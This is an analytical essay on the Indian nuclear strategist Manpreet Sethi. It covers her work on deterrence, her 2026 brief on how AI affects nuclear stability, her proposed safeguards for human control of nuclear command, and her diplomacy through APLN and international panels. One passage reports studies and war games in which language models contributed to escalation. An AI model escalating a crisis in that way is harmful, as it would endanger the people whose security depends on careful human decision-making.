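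Her introduction ends with proposals to reduce the risk. She wants states to renounce launching on warning of an attack, because deterrence depends on the certainty of retaliation rather than its speed. She also recommends universal no first use and a ban on attacks against nuclear command, including the satellites that support it. To reassure weaker states, she suggests seeking an equivalent of the treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe. She thinks war games between unofficial experts could help discredit the idea of limited nuclear war. She admits that these ideas may seem far-fetched today, but wants them ready for a better political moment.

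*Emerging Technologies and Southern Asian Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), which Sethi wrote with Rabia Akhtar of the University of Lahore, considers why new technologies are setting off an arms race between several pairs of nuclear states in the region. Akhtar had separately warned, in *Technological Determinism and Challenges to Deterrence in Southern Asia*, that states use new technology to look for the places where an opponent's deterrence is weakest. Indian and Pakistani experts may find technology easier to discuss than terrorism, since neither side has to accept the other's account of who starts the crises.

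### Four ways AI could destabilise deterrence

Sethi begins her January 2026 APLN policy brief, *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, with a limit on human control. Even if a person makes the final decision to use nuclear weapons, AI may have gathered, sorted and interpreted the information behind it.

AI could make second-strike forces seem less safe. It might help an attacker find mobile missiles on land, or even submarines in the deep ocean, by combining data from many sensors. A government that feared this could put its weapons on hair-trigger alert or build new ones to evade detection. Sethi gives the example of Russia's Poseidon, an autonomous underwater vehicle designed to carry a nuclear weapon.

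AI could also threaten nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that warn of attack, make decisions and transmit launch orders. Sethi worries about stolen secrets, broken encryption and faked messages, such as a video of a national leader making a nuclear threat.

Faster analysis might give leaders more time to decide, but it could also speed up the fighting and leave them less. Sethi recalls that President Kennedy chose a naval blockade in the Cuban missile crisis because it gave both sides time for a political solution.

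Finally, AI could lead a country to overestimate an opponent's ability to win. Even if the technology doesn't work well, a country that thinks it has fallen behind may plan to use nuclear weapons early, and one that wrongly thinks it is ahead may take more risks.

This analysis is in tension with her advice to India. In her chapter on the 2025 conflict, she urged the government to invest in "AI-driven platforms for intelligence gathering, signal analysis, and decision-making". India may want such systems to find militants, but Pakistan can't be sure that they won't also find its missile launchers. She doesn't say how India could acquire them without making Pakistan fear for its launchers.

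Sethi's brief includes her claim that "AI advances in quantum computing" endanger encryption, but quantum computing is a separate technology from AI, and quantum computers threaten some codes because of how they calculate. The danger may be real, but limits on military AI would do little to reduce it.

She also says that AI lacks the creativity to resolve a crisis. This is now hard to defend as a general statement about AI, because AI systems found original proofs for open mathematical problems in 2026.

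Creativity in mathematics isn't evidence of judgement in a crisis, though. A mathematician or a computer can check a proof step by step, and a failed attempt does little harm, but a leader in a nuclear crisis has to guess at an opponent's intentions and may get only one attempt. Su and colleagues point out that there have been too few nuclear crises to train an AI system on, and that language models have contributed to escalation in several studies and war games. Sethi's case for human decisions would be stronger if she based it on these problems instead of the claim about creativity.

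### Whether uncertainty is enough

Despite these dangers, Sethi maintains that the foundation of deterrence is intact. She argues that no attacker can ever be certain of a splendid first strike, which would destroy an opponent's nuclear forces or command so completely that the opponent could not retaliate.

A simple calculation, which is not hers, shows how much protection this gives. Suppose an attacker tries to destroy 170 warheads, SIPRI's estimate for Pakistan, and has the same independent chance *p* of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is *p*^170.

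| Chance of destroying each warhead | Chance that none survives | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | About 1 in 6,000 | 8.5 |
| 99% | About 18% | 1.7 |
| 99.9% | About 84% | 0.17 |

With a 95% success rate, which would be extraordinary for any military operation, the attacker would almost certainly face retaliation. Even at 99%, at least one warhead would survive about four times in five. These figures support Sethi, but the protection would shrink quickly if AI helped an attacker remove the last few per cent of error.

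Assuming that each warhead's survival is independent overstates the chance that some would survive. Warheads share bases, and SIPRI lists all of Pakistan's as stored and none as deployed. If the 170 warheads were at ten sites and an attacker had a 95% chance of destroying everything at each site, the chance that none survived would be about 60%. A single successful attack on the command system could also stop the surviving warheads from being used. Sethi is still right that certainty is impossible, but a reckless government might attack without it.

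The larger problem is that uncertainty affects the two sides differently. In the 99% case, the attacker sees an 82% chance of nuclear retaliation and should hold back, but the defender sees an 18% chance of losing all 170 of its warheads and can expect to lose nearly all of them even if some survive. If the defender's leaders believe an attack is coming, they may decide to fire first. A calm government would wait, because firing first would bring terrible retaliation, but a government may not be calm if it thinks war has already begun.

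Trinkunas and Lin (2026) argue that emerging technologies create incentives to strike first and affect leaders' psychology in a crisis, which undermines the rationality that deterrence relies on. They allow that adversaries may find ways to use the same technologies to restore the balance. Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, adds that AI can cause fear just by changing what leaders believe about survival, even if it isn't part of nuclear command.

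Sethi includes the same fear in her list of dangers, so her reassurance applies to only half of the problem. An attacker's uncertainty protects deterrence stability, but crisis stability depends on the defender having reason to believe that its weapons and command will survive.

### Her safeguards and the state of human control

The brief proposes seven safeguards:

- Separate the launch command physically from early-warning and decision-support systems, which engineers call an air gap.
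- Use AI only to support human judgement, and possibly bar it from drawing up policy options.
- Prohibit autonomous weapons for nuclear delivery.
- Give people more room to intervene and slow things down at every stage.
- Ban AI applications that can maliciously manipulate data in NC3 systems.
- Prohibit cyberattacks on NC3 and on crisis communication channels.
- Keep secure and trusted crisis channels, both electronic and human.

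Sethi concedes that "none of this" can be verified, and relies on each country's interest in avoiding a crisis it can't control. She is right about the air gap, since no government would let a rival inspect its launch system, but both sides can test the crisis channels by using them. She also thinks countries could take these steps alone, as long as they were fairly open about it.

Like Sethi, Su and colleagues want to ban autonomous nuclear weapons and improve hotlines. They would consider extending the ban to any platform that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, because a government could otherwise evade it by calling a system conventional. They also want standards for testing AI, and rules for military behaviour modelled on Cold War agreements about incidents at sea. A rival can see whether a ship or drone obeys such rules, which is an advantage over most of Sethi's safeguards.

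Khan's proposals are narrower and better suited to India and Pakistan. She suggests a hotline for drone incidents and a "pause-and-verify" rule that would require operators of automated air defences to seek a second confirmation before widening their targets. She also wants an informal understanding against cyber operations near nuclear command. Khan's plan deals with the conventional fighting in which a crisis would probably begin, whereas Sethi concentrates on nuclear systems. Sethi goes further in one respect, by considering a ban on AI-generated options. This addresses automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, which a promise of human control does not address.

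Governments have so far agreed on little beyond that promise. The United States, Britain and France committed to human control in 2022, and Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed it in November 2024. Sethi notes that sixty countries endorsed a similar principle at a conference in Seoul in September 2024, but that only three of them were nuclear weapon states. Her count follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only five such states, so it excludes Pakistan, which also endorsed the text.

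According to Su and colleagues, India, Russia, Israel and North Korea had no clear official position on AI in nuclear systems as of October 2025. The commander of Russia's missile forces had said that replacing humans in nuclear decisions was "currently impractical", which leaves room for a later change. Retired Indian officers have argued for human oversight, but they don't speak for the government. Khan found in March 2026 that neither India nor Pakistan had signalled support for letting machines make nuclear decisions, and that Pakistan wants binding limits on autonomous weapons in general, while India prefers voluntary norms.

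## The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Track II talks and international panels

Sethi admits that nobody could verify the AI safeguards she recommends, so they would work only between governments with some trust in each other. Much of her work outside India aims to get such governments talking, mostly through APLN and a series of expert panels.

### Her posts at APLN

APLN has more than 180 members in 26 countries. It publishes research and recommends policies to governments, and its long-term aim is to eliminate nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

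APLN was describing Sethi as a member by July 2021, when it posted a summary of her article *Nuclear Deterrence and Stability in South Asia*. She was on its board by August 2022. APLN's notice of her appointment as Senior Research Adviser is undated, but its picture is from April 2023, so she probably started around then. APLN listed her as Acting Director in September 2025, but she was a Senior Research Adviser again by January 2026, and APLN (2026) still gave her that title in August. She may have been filling in for Shatabhisha Shetty, who became Executive Director in March 2021, according to APLN's *Shatabhisha Shetty*.

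She also hosts the network's interview series, Talking Nuclear. APLN's *Is Asia-Pacific Nuclear Risk Quietly Getting Worse?* (2026) announced the third episode, in which she interviewed a former foreign secretary of Sri Lanka.

### Reducing nuclear risk in Southern Asia

In *Contemporary Nuclear Dynamics in Southern Asia*, a brief for APLN, Sethi (2022) ruled out limits on warhead numbers like those the United States and Russia negotiated. China builds its arsenal mainly against the United States, India builds against China and Pakistan, and Pakistan wants to deter India's conventional army as well as its nuclear weapons. She instead proposed confidence-building measures, which make each side's behaviour easier for the others to predict.

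Her most basic proposal is for talks in which each government explains what it fears and how it thinks about using nuclear weapons. If officials won't meet, governments could publish statements on the role of their weapons, separately or together. China is the main obstacle. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and China cites this to deny India and Pakistan any legitimate nuclear status. It also sees little use in a regional dialogue when its main adversary is outside the region. EurAsian Times' *Despite 'Bitter Rivalry', India, China Unlikely To Nuke Each Other* reports that the 119 experts SIPRI interviewed on the subject described China's legal argument as an excuse.

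Sethi also wants governments to show each other that their forces would survive an attack, which would help both deterrence stability and crisis stability. She therefore welcomes missile silos, submarines and robust command systems, and regards missile defences, multiple-warhead missiles and larger stockpiles as backward steps. Countries tend to build both kinds together, so an Indian planner can hardly welcome the first and ignore the second. In *China's New Nuclear Game* (2026), for example, she describes China's new silos and submarines, but also a rise in its warheads from 320 in 2020 to 620 in 2026.

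Permanently staffed hotlines would be easier to agree on because they don't require any country to change its doctrine. Sethi cites two events that needed quick explanation: India's accidental firing of a BrahMos missile in 2022 and reports in 2014 that militants had tried to hijack a Pakistani warship. But a hotline helps only if the listener believes the caller. India and Pakistan have diligently followed their existing agreements on paper, she writes, without gaining the trust those agreements were supposed to create. As of 2017, they had not agreed on any new nuclear risk-reduction measures for ten years.

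Sethi also proposes a formal commitment to keep nuclear forces at low alert and an end to missiles that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, but she considers both ideas remote for now. Pakistan and China find those missiles useful because an opponent who can't tell which ones are nuclear may hesitate to attack any of them.

Her brief also includes joint studies of what would happen if deterrence failed, along with films, art and simulation exercises for leaders. The Cuban missile crisis frightened the superpowers into arms control, and Southern Asia has had no comparable shared scare. The studies are meant to create that fear without a crisis. They could backfire, however, because Pakistan relies on India's fear of escalation, and a vivid account of nuclear war might strengthen Pakistan's threats.

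Finally, she suggests that the three countries exchange information on the safety and security of their nuclear power plants. This would be a relatively easy start, but it has the least to do with weapons.

Sethi blames India as well as its neighbours. She writes that India has made no effort to approach its adversaries about reducing nuclear risk, and that leaders in all three countries fear looking weak if they offer peace proposals.

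### A no-first-use agreement between China and India

In *Mayday, mayday*, a January 2026 column for The Korea Times, Sethi suggested a no-first-use agreement between China and India. She gave the idea one sentence in a list of moves that might improve the mood at that spring's NPT review conference, and did not say what the agreement would contain.

In a 2023 column on no first use, Sethi credited India's and China's pledges for the absence of nuclear threats in their border stand-off, which had then lasted three years. The stand-off is weak evidence that the pledges work, since neither country was close to a defeat that would have tempted it to make nuclear threats.

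An agreement would turn China's and India's separate no-first-use pledges into a commitment that later governments would find harder to drop. That could matter because the Carnegie Endowment has found growing scrutiny of the pledges inside both countries. Li adds in *Why a Substantive and Verifiable No-First-Use Treaty for Nuclear Weapons Is Possible* that a treaty could guide domestic debates about military programmes, some of which undermine a no-first-use commitment. For example, China and India could use a treaty to discuss missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads.

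China and India both say they favour a no-first-use treaty, but they propose different ones. China has proposed that "nuclear-weapon states" promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other, according to Oneindia's *China Urges UN*. The NPT's definition of that term excludes India. In October 2026, India repeated its offer to put its no-first-use pledge into a multilateral legal agreement, according to IANS's *India offers to put no-first-use of nuclear weapons commitment into multilateral legal* (2026). A multilateral agreement might let China join India in a commitment without recognising India separately, but only if China accepted a wider membership.

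The wording would also be difficult to agree on, because China's no-first-use pledge applies under any circumstances, while India's makes an exception for biological and chemical attacks. One country would have to change its pledge, or the agreement would have to allow for the difference.

The direct gain in safety would probably be small, because India's more dangerous rivalry is with Pakistan, which rejects no first use. The larger benefit would be diplomatic, because China would have to deal with India as a nuclear power, but that is also the best reason to expect China to refuse.

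### Track II talks

Sethi's role in Track II talks is poorly documented. APLN says she has taken part in India's Track II initiatives, and ORCA, a research organisation that interviewed her for its podcast, calls her a regular participant. Neither names a dialogue, date, counterpart or result. Participants often keep such meetings confidential so they can speak freely, which makes it impossible to tell whether the ones she attended had any effect.

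Sethi has done joint research with experts from neighbouring countries. For a project on the "nuclear trilemma" of China, India and Pakistan, which APLN ran with the Toda Peace Institute, she wrote *Understanding the Nuclear Landscape in Southern Asia* (2023). It compares India's rivalries with Pakistan and China, looking at the causes of conflict, the similarities between the rivals and the effects on their stockpiles.

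She has also co-chaired the Working Group on Reducing Pathways to Nuclear Use at Harvard University's Belfer Center, whose work led to the 2024 monograph on escalation. Pakistani scholars worked with her on it and on an article, although the Indian and Pakistani governments had no nuclear dialogue. Chinese scholars have been harder to recruit, although APLN has Chinese members, including Li.

### Government panels and the Doomsday Clock

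Sethi's biographies list her as a member of the Indian Prime Minister's Informal Group on Disarmament in 2012 but do not describe the group's recommendations or her contribution. In 2021 the UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters invited her to present her views, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

The International Group of Eminent Persons for a World without Nuclear Weapons left a much fuller record. Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, announced the group in 2022, and it first met in Hiroshima that December. Its 15 members came from the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises and seven other countries, including India. After six meetings, the group published its recommendations in *Stepping Back from the Nuclear Precipice* (2025).

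The group asked nuclear-armed states to stop making nuclear threats, keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, refrain from cyberattacks on command networks and give notice of missile launches. It wanted the United States and Russia to keep to the limits of New START, their last treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. It also suggested that the five recognised powers invite the other nuclear-armed states into their regular talks, which would give India the nuclear discussion with China that Sethi wants. Sethi wants every nuclear power to pledge no first use, but the group more cautiously asked states to explore ways to increase confidence in such pledges.

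The Hiroshima Peace Media Center complained in *International Group of Eminent Persons to make proposals next summer* (2024) that after four meetings the group had avoided its main subject and was still discussing how to manage risks, especially from AI, on the assumption that nuclear weapons would continue to exist. Some members had even endorsed deterrence, which the group's predecessor had called dangerous in 2019. The group partly addressed this criticism in its final recommendations, writing that deterrence should not be "the final form of security" and asking states to discuss alternatives, but it set no date for abolition.

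Japan submitted the recommendations to the preparatory committee for the NPT review conference in April 2025. Sethi helped present them at a webinar on 20 February 2026, where the conference's president-designate, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, responded to them, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's *3rd Webinar on the International Group of Eminent Persons* (2026).

The conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a statement that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected to the removal of a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blamed the deadlock on this single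 regional issue, though Viet said there were difficulties with other sections too. The conference therefore did not adopt the nine commitments that the Eminent Persons had proposed for the final document, for reasons largely outside the group's control.

India has never joined the NPT, but Alvira argues in *Memo from New York* that India still benefits from the treaty and that a weaker treaty means less international pressure on China.

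Sethi's most visible panel is the Science and Security Board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which she joined in July 2024, as Starkey (2024) announced. The board sets the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. On 27 January 2026 it moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. The board sets the time by collective judgement and also considers climate change, biology and new technologies, so the four-second change doesn't measure a rise in the chance of nuclear war.

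The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) counts the India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025 among three military operations that year with a risk of nuclear escalation. It describes breached red lines, nuclear brinkmanship and disinformation, and, like India, traces the fighting to "cross-border terrorism". Sethi's chapter on the conflict was more approving of India's campaign.

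The Bulletin recommends that all nuclear adversaries discuss their doctrines and set up crisis channels. Sethi's 2022 brief contains the same two proposals, but they are too common among arms control experts to be evidence of her influence on the board.

BASIC, where she holds her 2026 fellowship, also lists her as co-chair of Watch Tower, a UN initiative that monitors science and technology.

### Defending an arsenal while working for disarmament

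Sethi defends India's nuclear weapons but also works with organisations that want to abolish them everywhere. Besides APLN, these include the Nuclear Abolition Forum, where she is a consultant. India's government likewise committed itself to both a credible minimum deterrent and universal, verifiable disarmament in the Permanent Mission of India's *High Level Segment on 24 Feb 2026* (2026).

The two are compatible in her theory, which would let India give up its weapons if everyone else did. Until then, she wants governments to limit what the weapons are for. In *Back to Basics*, Sethi (2017) proposed that India publicly renounce open-ended growth in warheads and weapons designed for fighting a nuclear war, and challenge China and Pakistan to do the same. If they cheated, India would still be able to retaliate. She wrote that the proposal was not a case for disarmament, although disarmament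 "could be a welcome collateral benefit".

What she writes for international readers can be harder to reconcile with her books. In her Korea Times column she wrote that countries "naively believe" their nuclear weapons guarantee their security. Taken literally, this includes India. She was probably criticizing the arms race and nuclear threats, which she condemned in the same sentence, but a reader in Seoul would not guess from the column that she considers India's deterrent sound.

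Critics often accuse nuclear-armed states of talking about disarmament in order to postpone it. India's position is vulnerable to this criticism because a government that will disarm only when everyone does can always wait for someone else. Judging from her published work, Sethi would probably reply that frightened governments won't disarm, and that no first use and limits on new weapons are useful in themselves because they reduce the fear. She might add that a treaty has little effect if nuclear-armed states stay out of it. Her 2020 article on the treaty banning nuclear weapons is titled *Disarming the Unarmed*.

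This is a good defence of no first use, which India already practises, but it works less well for the size of the arsenal. When Sethi proposed her pledge in 2017, she put India's stockpile at 110 to 120 warheads, and SIPRI's estimate for 2026 is 190. The increase might not have broken the pledge, because she exempted whatever India needed to guarantee unacceptable damage, and China's arsenal was growing much faster. But if India's restraint depends on China's, India can put it off indefinitely, like disarmament. Sethi could answer the critics better by naming a size at which India should stop building. Her theory allows for one, since she holds that deterrence does not require parity.
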